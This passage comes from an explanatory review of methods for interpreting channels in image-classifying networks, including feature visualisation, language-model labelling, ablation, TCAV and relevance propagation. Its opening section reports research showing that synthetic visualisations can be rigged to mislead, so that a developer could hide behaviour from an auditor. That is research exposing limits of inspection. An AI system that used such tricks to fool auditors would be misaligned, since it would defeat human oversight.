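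Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that synthetic images can be completely unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They connected a new unit to two existing units in InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts. They also added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images generated during the search for a synthetic image. The classifier suppresses the doughnut signal when the input is a photograph and the feather signal during the search. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut.

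Geirhos and colleagues could do the same for every unit in the last layer, and even make the images show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, which needs no classifier, they made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce almost identical images without any loss of accuracy. A company could in theory use such tricks to hide something from an auditor, although they consider this rarely plausible. They wanted to prove that a unit's synthetic images can differ from what it responds to in normal use.

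They then looked for signs of this in an unmodified InceptionV1. For each class, they made a synthetic image and compared its activations in each layer with those of photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity scores so that 1 was typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 of two photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, which means the network processed a synthetic cat and a photographed cat about as differently as a cat and an aeroplane. The similarity rose only in the last third.

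Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that finding a channel's strongest activation reveals little about its other activations. Suppose a channel's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a person knows exactly which images produce these two values. For any other image, a guess of 5 can't be wrong by more than 5. The researchers prove that, without strong assumptions about the function that maps images to activations, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. This holds even if the person knows that the function is a neural network.

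The proof concerns the worst case, and real channels are more predictable. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, participants who saw only synthetic images were right 82% of the time, so the images must contain some information. The comparison of activations also tested only units in the last layer and one way of making the images. Newer methods such as *VITAL*, which adjusts an image until earlier layers respond as they do to real photographs, might do better in that comparison. Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthetic images for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining them with photographs. They add that photographs aren't completely reliable either, since others have shown that a network's top-activating images can also be manipulated.

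### A language model as the reader

Large language models that accept images can now do the naming. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, describe a system that explains the decisions of a VGG-16 in ordinary language. It uses concept relevance propagation, which estimates how much each channel contributed to a decision, and GPT-4o, a language model by OpenAI. For each photograph, the system works as follows:

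1. Find the five channels that contributed most to the predicted class, with a heatmap for each that shows where in the photograph it mattered.
2. For each channel, retrieve other images that represent it best, again with heatmaps.
3. Ask the language model to name the visual pattern that these images have in common. The instructions say that a convolutional filter must be able to recognise it.
4. Give the model the original photograph, the heatmap and the name. It decides whether the highlighted area shows the named thing itself, something that looks similar, something that often occurs with it, or none of these.
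5. Ask the model how the recognised thing is related to the predicted class. It may be the object itself, a part of it, something that often appears with it, or unrelated.
6. Ask the model to combine the five answers into a short summary, using only the text.

In one example, the network labelled a photograph "American chameleon" with 86% confidence. The language model named the channels "lizards" (41% of the relevance), "elongated shapes with distinct edges" (21%), "elongated green leaves or stems" (21%), a rough, scaly texture (9%) and "circular holes or openings" (8%). The images for the last channel showed cassette reels and birdhouse entrances, and the heatmap highlighted the lizard's eye. The system's explanation was that the eye is round and belongs to the lizard.

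In a second example, a photograph of a cheeseburger, the third most relevant channel seemed to respond to wooden sticks and matches, and the heatmap highlighted French fries. The language model's explanation was that fries look like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. This may be true of the network, but the language model based it on general knowledge about food. It could have found a reason just as easily if the heatmap had highlighted a plate or a napkin. The system allows the language model to answer that a channel is unrelated to the class, but also instructs it to look for things that often occur together when the named thing is absent. Freiesleben warns that such explanations assume that channels stand for human concepts, and will be faulty if that assumption is wrong.

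Kůr and colleagues tested the system with a questionnaire about eight photographs, which 21 volunteers answered. These are the shares who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | Strongest channel | All five channels |
|---|---|---|
| The name describes a pattern common to the example images | 94% | 78% |
| The description identifies the highlighted areas | 85% | 61% |
| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 92% | 67% |
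| The explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 92% | 65% |

Three-quarters of participants found the summary helpful, but only a third found it more helpful than the separate descriptions. So people who saw the same images as the language model mostly accepted the names. But they didn't have to predict anything, and the researchers didn't test whether they would reject false explanations. A plausible but invented explanation could have received the same ratings.

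### Readers that run experiments

MAIA, which Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a language model experiment on a channel before describing it. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the model can retrieve images that activate the channel strongly, generate new images and edit existing ones. For the channel in the invented example, it could start with the label "dog", generate one image of a dog and one of a cat in the same garden, and compare the activations. If both were high because of the flowers in the garden, it could remove the flowers and measure again. This could correct a label based only on the top images, provided that the model runs the right experiment.

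These experiments take much more work than looking at the images once. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for thousands of features but feasible for a handful. It presents a method that first reduces the number of concepts a classifier needs, so that only the remaining ones have to be named this way.

Other recent systems keep the quick naming step and add a test. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a language model describes a feature of a vision-language model from up to five of its strongest examples. It is then given new examples, some that activate the feature and some random, and picks those that fit the description. In early results, adding heatmaps to the images typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2, on a measure that combines hits and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Random examples make this test fairly easy, since few of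 them will closely resemble what activates the feature. If the feature responds to spoked wheels, for instance, the test can't show that "wheel" is too broad a description unless it includes solid wheels.

People can also take this kind of test with descriptions written by a program. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested five medical experts on a system that searches medical texts. The experts read a unit's description and a passage, and judged whether the passage would activate the unit. Their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, where guessing would give about 15. The 30 units came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is weak evidence about an average unit and no evidence about images.

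Using a language model saves most of the labour of naming. It also makes the process more consistent, since every channel gets the same instructions and no human reader gets tired. But a model that sees only the top images will miss what a person would miss, and will call the channel in the example "dog". It also can't tell that a synthetic image is misleading by looking at it. When the same model writes and checks a description, it may repeat its mistake in the check.

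In a large comparison on two vision networks, Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowd workers whether descriptions fitted images from across a channel's range, and calculated how well the ratings correlated with the channel's activations. Choosing the most informative images to show and accounting for rating errors reduced the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions overall came from Linear Explanations, a method that two of the researchers developed. It describes a channel as a weighted list, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and did better than recent methods based on language models. Weighted lists have an advantage when descriptions are scored by correlation, because the weights can reflect weaker responses as well as the strongest ones. For the same reason, they suit polysemantic channels better than a single name does.

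### Curve detectors and the case for inspection

People who defend inspection can point out that a reading can be tested afterwards. Someone has to notice a pattern that is on no list of concepts, such as the windows above wheels in Olah and colleagues' car detector, before anyone can test it. The common suspicion that researchers publish only their clearest examples also has limited support. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people predicted the responses of channels chosen as especially interpretable and of randomly chosen ones.

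The best-known example of a reading that survived further tests is the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe in *Zoom In*. These are channels in an early part of InceptionV1, each of which seems to respond to curved lines in a particular orientation. The researchers checked this reading in several ways:

- They looked at photographs that activated the channels moderately as well as strongly. The weaker ones showed less perfect curves, or curves in a slightly different orientation, and not something unrelated.
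- They drew artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The channels responded near the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- They rotated photographs that activated one channel. Its response gradually faded, and the channel for the next orientation took over.
- They read the weights that connect the channels to earlier layers, and found a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. When they set such weights by hand, the resulting channels behaved much like the originals.

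Any of these tests could have contradicted the label. Checking moderate activations addresses the bias towards extreme images, and the drawings don't depend on what appears together in photographs. The weights are a different kind of evidence because they don't rely on a choice of images.

Most other labels are harder to test this way. A curve has a simple geometric definition, so a program can draw one at any angle and change nothing else. To test "shop window", an experimenter would need pictures of the same street with and without the window, the lettering and the goods on display. Image generators can now supply such pictures, but the experimenter then has to check that nothing else in the picture changed.

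## Testing whether a decision depends on a channel or a concept

A channel labelled "wheel" responds to wheels, whether the label came from annotated images or manual inspection. The label doesn't show that the network uses the channel to classify a photograph as "car". Later layers may give the channel's output almost no weight, or it may raise the score for "bicycle" and lower the score for "car". To test whether the classification depends on the channel, researchers either change the channel's output and measure the change in the class score, or calculate how much the channel contributed to the score.

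### Removing one channel

In channel ablation, the experimenter runs the network on the same images twice, once unchanged and once with the channel's activation map replaced by a constant:

effect of channel k on class c = average of [f_c(x) − f_c(x without channel k)]

Here f_c is the score (logit) for class c, and x runs over images of that class. If the "car" logit averages 8 with the wheel channel and 6.5 without it, the effect is 1.5. For a single photograph, the difference between its two logits shows how much that decision depended on the channel. Many studies measure the loss of accuracy instead, which misses any change too small to alter the predicted label.

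The choice of constant matters, just as the choice of fill matters when a patch covers part of an image. Zero suits a wheel channel that is inactive in most images, because the channel is already zero whenever there is no wheel. But a channel with a value close to 10 in every image hardly helps to tell cars from trucks, and setting it to zero could still disrupt the later layers, which received values close to 10 throughout training. Replacing it with its average would leave the scores almost unchanged.

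*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared setting channels to zero with setting them to their average value, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Using the average did more damage, so all the other experiments in the paper used zero. One possible reason is that many channels rarely take their average value. If a wheel channel has a value of 10 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.5, and setting it to that average would give the later layers a weak wheel signal everywhere. However, the smaller damage from zero doesn't show that zero is the right choice for every channel.

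Redundancy can hide a channel's effect. If two channels respond to wheels and either is enough for the full score, removing one leaves the score unchanged, just as covering one of two wheels in a photograph does when either wheel is enough. Removing channels in groups can reveal the effect, but a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and far more groups of three or four. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes Neuron Shapley, a method by Ghorbani and Zou that sets channels to zero in different combinations and estimates a Shapley value for each channel, so that channels that matter only together also receive credit.

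Some networks, such as ResNets, can also bypass a whole layer through shortcut connections that carry activations past it unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues set the channels in one layer of a ResNet-34 to zero, one after another, and the average confidence was still above 80% when all of them were zero. Naming every channel in that layer correctly could therefore explain little about the network's decisions.

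### Ski resorts without snow

Bau and colleagues combined labels with ablation in their 2020 study of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. They first compared the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer with 1,825 concepts, and one channel matched aeroplanes. Five of the scene classes relate to aviation, including "hangar" and "runway", but their pictures don't always show an aeroplane. The match alone therefore doesn't show whether the network needs the channel to recognise a hangar.

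To find out which channels each class depended on, the researchers set one channel at a time to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how well it still distinguished that class from all the others, on a balanced scale where guessing gives 50%. For "ski resort", the four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers went on to remove whole groups of channels:

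| Channels removed | "Ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy understates the damage. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. Yet the accuracy over all classes hardly changed. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important channels lowered its score to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

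Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training images and measured the damage from zeroing them on separate images, so the ranking wasn't just fitted to the test images. They also found support for the ranking without zeroing any channels, by changing pictures imperceptibly so that the network mislabeled them. In one example, where it labeled a ski resort a bedroom, channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and channels for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 such pictures, the channels that changed most were those ranked as important for the original class and the false one.

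These experiments show that the decision depends on particular channels. They are weaker evidence that it depends on the concepts those channels are labeled with, because removing the "snow" channel also removes its response to anything else, perhaps clouds and white walls. To test whether the decision depends on snow, an experimenter would also have to change the snow in the picture.

### Are the channels that people can name the important ones?

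Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They measured each channel's selectivity for the class that activates it most, using the comparison of averages from the previous section. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks, more selective channels tended to matter less (a rank correlation of −0.43), mainly because of the early layers. The researchers warned that studying highly selective channels, or searching for the images that activate a channel most, may be misleading.

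But a channel that responds to wheels is easy to name, even though it isn't selective for any single class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features such as wheels, and that their result may not apply to that kind of selectivity.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes hides large losses in individual classes. They removed a channel that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and for "bedroom" by 15. Removing another channel, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. Even a loss of that size lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.14 points.

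For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. With 365 classes and 200 test images for each, the largest drop will be partly due to chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of channels, and this lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing single channels did.

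The two groups' measurements are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective channels matter less for overall accuracy, but also found that they matter more for the class whose accuracy falls most when a channel is removed. The link with this worst-hit class was weaker for channels that matched a concept well. The researchers take this as a sign that these channels contribute to many classes. Consistent with this, Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that channels among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than channels important for one class or none.

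A channel's concept scores also help predict which decision depends on it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a channel's IoU with each concept, which class would suffer most if the channel were removed. On networks it hadn't been trained on, the classifier was right for 39% of channels, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. It was still wrong for most channels, so a concept label can be a reason to test a channel but can't replace the test.

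Removing several channels gave clearer results. The researchers repeatedly removed the channel whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Class accuracy fell by 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of channels at random had a negligible effect.

How much a single channel matters also depends on training. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the channels of the last convolutional layer, removing one of those channels did much less damage to the recognition of any class, and fewer channels matched a concept. Batch normalisation also reduced the damage. The information in a channel may therefore matter even if removing the channel has little effect, because training may have spread that information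 over many channels.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes earlier work in which ablating a channel sometimes hurt a class other than the one the channel was selective for, and gains in other classes could make up for the loss. It also points out that ablation can only test what a trained network relies on. Ablation therefore can't show whether a network needs to develop selective channels, but *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that it doesn't, and that learning them can sometimes make it perform worse.

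### Methods that don't remove anything

Removing 512 channels one at a time for the 36,500 validation images of Places365 would take almost 19 million runs, although a program can reuse the results of earlier layers. Single channels may also be the wrong unit, because a network can spread a concept over many of them. Three other methods connect channels or concepts to a decision in different ways, and none of them needs concepts outlined pixel by pixel:

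| Method | What the user supplies | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Channel ablation | Images, and a constant to replace the channel | One image or a class |
| TCAV | Examples of a concept, random images, and images of a class | A class |
| Sparse channel selection | The training images with their class labels | Channels for a class, then heatmaps for one image |
| Concept relevance propagation | An image and a class, plus a collection of images for showing what each channel represents | One image |

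### TCAV: a direction learned from examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by example. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", their method, TCAV, works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
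3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v, at right angles to the boundary and pointing towards the striped pictures, represents the concept.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how the "zebra" logit would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the logit would rise.

Step 4 uses the directional derivative

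S(x) = ∇f(x) · v

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the logit reacts to each activation. Take a layer with only two activations, a concept direction of (0.8, 0.6) and a gradient of (2, −1). The result is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so a small step towards "striped" raises the logit. If S is positive for 85 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.85.

Any set of pictures, even one without a common theme, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, dots had seemed important for zebras, but they failed this test. Stripes remained the most important of the patterns tested.

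The user can test concepts that no annotator has outlined. Using thirty pictures per concept, found with a search engine, Kim and colleagues showed that arms mattered more than other concepts for "dumbbell". They also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A kind of aneurysm typical of more severe disease had a high score for the mild grade, and the network often graded mild cases too severely. A doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give this sign less weight. The aneurysms are a plausible cause of the error, but the score alone doesn't prove it.

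TCAV counts only the sign of S, so a tiny influence on every zebra photograph gives the same score as a large one. The derivative also describes only the effect of a small change from the photograph as it is. If the logit stops rising once the network has detected enough stripes, S can be close to zero for a zebra that the network recognised by its stripes.

The direction can also include things that merely accompany the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures of CEOs showed suits. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Network Visualizations* that the choice of pictures can bias the result. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, two datasets gave almost unrelated directions for the same concept, which suggests that this problem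 can be large.

### Sparse selection: channels that predict a class

To select the relevant channels for each class, Oramas and colleagues run the training images through the network and record how strongly each channel responds to each image. Then they fit a linear model that predicts the class labels from these responses:

minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², where the absolute weights for each class add up to at most μ

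X contains the responses, L the labels and W the weights. The limit μ forces most weights to zero, and the channels with nonzero weights are selected. A larger μ selects more channels. For a new photograph, a program multiplies each channel's response by its weight for the predicted class, then shows the user heatmaps for the channels with the largest products. If a wheel channel has a response of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and a window channel has a response of 1 and a weight of 0.8, their products are 2 and 0.8, so the wheel channel ranks first.

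As a check, Oramas and colleagues set the selected channels to zero. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random channels from the same layers. It fell further when the selection also included units in fully connected layers.

The model in this method predicts the labels that people gave the images, not the network's output. A channel that responds to roads could help to predict "car" even if the network's later layers didn't use it. If two channels respond to wheels in the same way, the model needs only one of them, although the network may use both. The ablation shows that the network uses at least some of the selected channels, but random channels are a weak baseline, since many of them may not matter for any particular class.

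### Concept relevance propagation: dividing up one score

Achtibat and colleagues start from the score for one photograph and divide it among the channels. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network, from each unit to its inputs:

relevance passed from j to i = (contribution of i to j / total input of j) × relevance of j

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6. A wheel channel contributes 4 to its input, a window channel 1 and a grass channel −2, for a total of 3. Relevance propagation splits the 6 in proportion to these contributions, so the wheel channel receives 4/3 × 6 = 8, the window channel 2 and the grass channel −4, which add up to 6 again. Ordinary relevance propagation continues to the pixels with all channels mixed. Concept relevance propagation keeps the relevance of a chosen channel and sets that of the others in its layer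 to zero before continuing. This produces a heatmap for that channel alone, whose values sum to the channel's share of the score.

In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. The separate channel heatmaps showed one channel for red spots and one for black eyes at the head, and two for dotted patterns on the body. The dotted patterns were the most relevant. The researchers named each channel by looking at other pictures in which it had been relevant, so the names are still subjective, as in manual inspection.

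Relevance is calculated by dividing up a score, without removing any channels. Achtibat and colleagues therefore tested it by ablation on 250 pictures that a VGG-16 had classified with more than 50% confidence. In a late layer of 512 channels, setting the 14 most relevant ones to zero lowered the confidence by 85% on average. When they started with the least relevant, they had to remove almost all the channels to get the same drop. This is partly because some channels have negative relevance, and removing them supports the prediction. Still, the ranking clearly identified channels on which individual decisions depended.

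The method can also reveal an unwanted cue. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark, and several channels responded to written characters. Removing the 20 most relevant of the channels active at the watermark showed that they helped the network but weren't decisive for the label "safe". One of them also responded to watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers. The network used the same channel for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would have removed useful evidence for other classes.

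### Band-aids and skin cancer

Achtibat and colleagues found a more serious case in a VGG-16 trained on ISIC, a dataset of skin lesion photographs. Many of them include colourful band-aids, which have no diagnostic meaning. For one such photograph, the most relevant channel in a late layer was number 248, which responded to band-aids, and the most relevant channel in the first layer responded to yellow.

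The researchers then tested whether band-aids affected the diagnosis. They copied the activations at the position of a band-aid in one photograph into 160 randomly chosen photographs without band-aids. On average, the score for an ordinary mole rose the most of any class, and the score for melanoma, a skin cancer, fell the most. In some cases, the predicted diagnosis changed.

Copying activations also overwrites whatever was at that position, possibly part of the lesion, which could itself explain the change in score. The reverse experiment makes this explanation less likely. When the researchers replaced the activations at the band-aid in 25 photographs with average activations for plain skin, the score for an ordinary mole fell. Together, the results are good evidence that the network treats a band-aid as a sign of a harmless lesion.

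These experiments give less specific evidence about channel 248, because the researchers copied the activations of all channels at the chosen position, and any of them could have changed the score. Channels 248 and 506 both became more relevant when the researchers added a band-aid and less relevant when they replaced one. Setting only these channels to zero would test how much of the effect depends on them.

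### Strong responses that hardly count

The images that activate a channel most strongly may not be the ones for which the network uses it. Achtibat and colleagues describe a channel in a VGG-16 that responded most strongly to brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. When they ranked pictures by the channel's relevance to the decision, the top classes were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The channel ranked second in its layer for the most relevant picture, an alligator, but 27th for the most activating one, an ambulance, where it accounted for 0.8% of the relevance. Someone who looked only at the top-activating images might have called it a car channel and missed that the network used it to recognise reptiles by their scales.

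A response can also count against a class. In another VGG-16, several channels that responded to buttons and keys were active for both laptops and remote controls. The channels for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while one for keyboard layouts did the opposite. All of them could reasonably be labelled "buttons", but that label would not show this difference.

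*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares removing patterns of activation with removing patterns of contribution to the output. In the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing the activation patterns most closely linked to a class hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Contribution patterns were better targets for removal. This result may not hold to the same degree in convolutional networks.

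*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports an ablation experiment in convolutional networks. The method reconstructs an image from each channel and ranks the channels by how much of the reconstruction lies in a chosen region, here the tail of a Birman cat. Removing higher-ranked channels affected the class predictions more, and the ranking from this single picture also worked for other pictures of the class. So location can help find influential channels, at least for this region and class.

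Channels may also influence a decision through what is missing from the picture. *What is Missing?* (2026) inserts the image patch that activates a channel least into other pictures and compares the effect with that of random patches. In the final layer, this significantly inhibited all 512 channels of a VGG-19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50. Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of the effect, but a further experiment found that such inhibition also affects the ResNet-50's predictions. A channel labelled "wheel" could therefore be most active when there is a wheel and no grass, and neither its top-activating images nor its IoU for "wheel" would make the second condition obvious.

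## Studies that ran the methods on the same network

When two methods are run on different networks, a difference in their results could come from the methods or from the networks. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, avoided this problem by applying an annotated dataset, manual inspection and occlusion to the same network. They wanted to know whether its channels respond to semantic parts, which are parts of objects that people can name, such as a wheel or a leg. Earlier papers had suggested that channels do, mostly on the basis of a few images.

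The network was an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect 20 kinds of object. The main results concern the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer.

### Finding annotated parts

The dataset, PASCAL-Part, contains photographs in which annotators outlined the parts of objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used 105 parts from 16 classes of object. Network Dissection measures how well a channel's active area overlaps with a concept, but they turned each channel into a detector that draws boxes:

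1. Crop a photograph to the object and run the network on it.
2. Find every local maximum in the channel's activation map, however weak. Each one is a detection, and its activation is its score.
3. Predict a box around the part from the position of the maximum and the activations next to it, using a linear model fitted for that channel and part.
4. Count the detection as correct if the IoU of the predicted and annotated boxes is at least 0.4.

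The result is an average precision. A program goes through the detections from strongest to weakest and, at each correct one, calculates the share of detections so far that were correct. The average precision is the mean of these shares over all annotated instances of the part, with zero for each instance the channel misses.

The researchers deliberately made the test easy by removing most of the background, using photographs from the network's own training set and allowing combinations of channels. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates so far, chose the channels for each part. Over all parts, the average precision was 19.0% for the best single channel and 24.2% for the best combination. Without the predicted boxes, the best single channel reached only 6.1%, because a receptive field in this layer covers most of the object. All 256 channels together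 scored 9.2%, because the irrelevant ones added many false detections.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as emerging if the best combination of channels has an average precision above 30%. Of the 105 parts, 34 emerged. Horses' torsos scored 72.3% and cats' heads 59.1%, but horses' ears scored 6.6% and people's feet 2.6%. For people's heads, a single channel did as well as any combination, whereas the best combination for the body of an aeroplane had 49 channels. Large parts generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and average precision, but bicycle wheels and people's heads scored high despite being small.

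If false detections are ignored and a combination only has to find more than half of a part's instances, the number of parts that qualify rises from 34 to 71.

### Naming the same channels by eye

The dataset test can't find parts that nobody annotated, such as a car's door handle. For the manual test, two expert annotators looked at all 4,096 combinations of channel and class. For each combination, they saw the ten photographs of that class that activated the channel most, with the active areas highlighted. If the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven photographs, the annotators named it and said whether it was a part, background or something else, such as a colour.

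Each annotator handled half of the classes and, as a check, one class from the other half. The annotators chose the same type of answer in 79% of these shared cases. In 78% of all answers, they said that the areas had nothing in common, so two people answering at random in the same proportions would agree about 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore only about 0.44, although the researchers call the agreement high.

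On average, 18 of the 256 channels, or 7%, responded to a part of a given class. The share that responds to parts of any class could be higher, because a channel that responds to wheels can count as a part channel for cars and as unnamed for cats. One channel responded to wheels in cars, legs in cows and paws in cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it responds to something more general that people don't recognise. All three parts are usually at the bottom of the cropped picture, so their position may partly explain the response.

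The annotators found 59 of the dataset's 105 parts. They also found 29 parts that the dataset lacks (the published list has only 28), including bicycle spokes, the neck of a bottle, a car's grille and the bellies of several animals.

### Why one test found 34 parts and the other 59

The two tests often disagreed about which parts emerge:

| | Passed the manual test | Failed the manual test |
|---|---|---|
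| Passed the dataset test | 24 | 10 |
| Failed the dataset test | 35 | 36 |

The two tests agreed on 60 of the 105 parts, a kappa of only 0.18. Ten parts passed only the dataset test, mostly because of naming. Four are animals' torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower names such as "back" and "belly". Another four are views of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which people don't usually think of as parts.

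Thirty-five parts passed only the manual test, in which annotators saw ten photographs per channel and class. The dataset test used every instance of a part and counted false detections. Suppose a collection contains 200 car mirrors and a channel's ten strongest detections are all on mirrors. Only one in five of its later detections is correct, and it finds 120 mirrors in total. An inspector who sees the top ten photographs will call it a mirror channel. It also finds 60% of the mirrors, so it would pass the lenient criterion. But 440 of its 560 detections are wrong, and its average precision is about 19%.

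The name "mirror" fairly describes this channel's strongest responses, but a strong claim that the channel detects mirrors would have to be based on average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think that earlier papers overestimated how well channels match parts because they looked at only a few strong activations. The number 34 depends on the 30% threshold and on how precisely the boxes have to fit, so it isn't a natural limit. Combining channels also raises the number, and the annotators didn't consider combinations.

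### The few channels that matter for a class

To find out which channels the class scores depend on, the researchers set each of the 256 channels to zero in turn and measured the average fall in the class score. They called a channel discriminative for a class if the fall was larger than two standard deviations of all 256 falls. On average, each class had nine discriminative channels.

That number follows partly from the definition. If the falls were only random noise around zero, about six of the 256 channels would still pass on average. Removing whole groups of channels gives better evidence. When the researchers removed all the discriminative channels for a class, the average class score fell by 48.6 from its original 69.2, or about 5.4 per channel. When they removed the roughly 247 others instead, it fell by 28.8, or about 0.12 per channel. The two falls add up to more than the original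 score, which suggests that part of the score depends on channels from both groups.

The manual test had already recorded what these channels respond to:

| What the channel responds to | All channels | Discriminative channels |
|---|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else that people could name | 10% | 30% |
| No concept | 78% | 18% |

Channels that respond to a part are much more likely to be discriminative than channels that match no concept. For a typical class, about four of the 18 part channels are discriminative, compared with one or two of the 200 channels that match no concept. An inspector who starts with the most important channels will therefore find recognisable parts much more often than one who goes through the whole layer. But removing any one of the other 14 or so part channels has little effect.

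A list of parts would also leave out much of what the network uses. The "something else" row consists mostly of pieces of parts, such as the bottom of a bicycle wheel, and several parts together. The annotators could not describe the 18% in the last row in words.

It is also hard to see which channels do harm. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) presents a tool for viewing activation maps. In its user study, participants picked out channels that seemed to respond wrongly for the classification. When the researchers removed all of these channels, the model's performance stayed the same, so either the channels had little influence or other channels made up for their loss.

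### Covering the annotated parts

For the occlusion test, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues covered one annotated part at a time, following its outline, and measured how far the class score fell. They set the covered pixels to zero after subtracting the average image from the input, so the fill was in effect the average image, although they describe the parts as blacked out.

For bicycles, covering the wheels had the largest effect, and covering any other part had little. The doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and the windows mattered most for buses. The researchers point out that other objects often hide a bus's wheels in these photographs. The torso mattered for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs, which often appear in close-up.

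These results fit the channel ablations. The most discriminative channels for bicycles were active on the wheels, those for cats mainly on the head, and some of those for birds on the wings. Covering each of these parts also lowered the score for its class. Because the ablations used photographs with nothing covered, this agreement makes it less likely that the fill alone caused the drops in score.

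Parts that lowered the score more when covered also tended to have a higher average precision in the dataset test, with a correlation of 0.65. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that discriminative parts emerge much more than others. However, size could explain most of this correlation, because larger parts both lowered the score more (a correlation of 0.87) and had a higher average precision (0.7). If all three relationships are roughly linear, the correlation among parts of equal size is only about 0.1. The correlations across all parts therefore give little support to the researchers' conclusion, although bicycle wheels do support it, since they are fairly small but easy to detect and important to the class.

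The researchers also warn that the outline of a covered part stays visible and may still help the network. They didn't compare the parts with other regions of the same size.

*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) compares regions that people marked as evidence with masks from a segmentation network, using a ResNet-50 that recognises how photographs are composed. Deleting the human-marked regions had a larger effect than deleting random regions of equal area. The segmentation masks matched the human regions less well, but deleting the areas they covered caused still larger drops. People can therefore mark regions that affect a network's output but miss the ones that affect it most.

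### Human ratings of Network Dissection's labels

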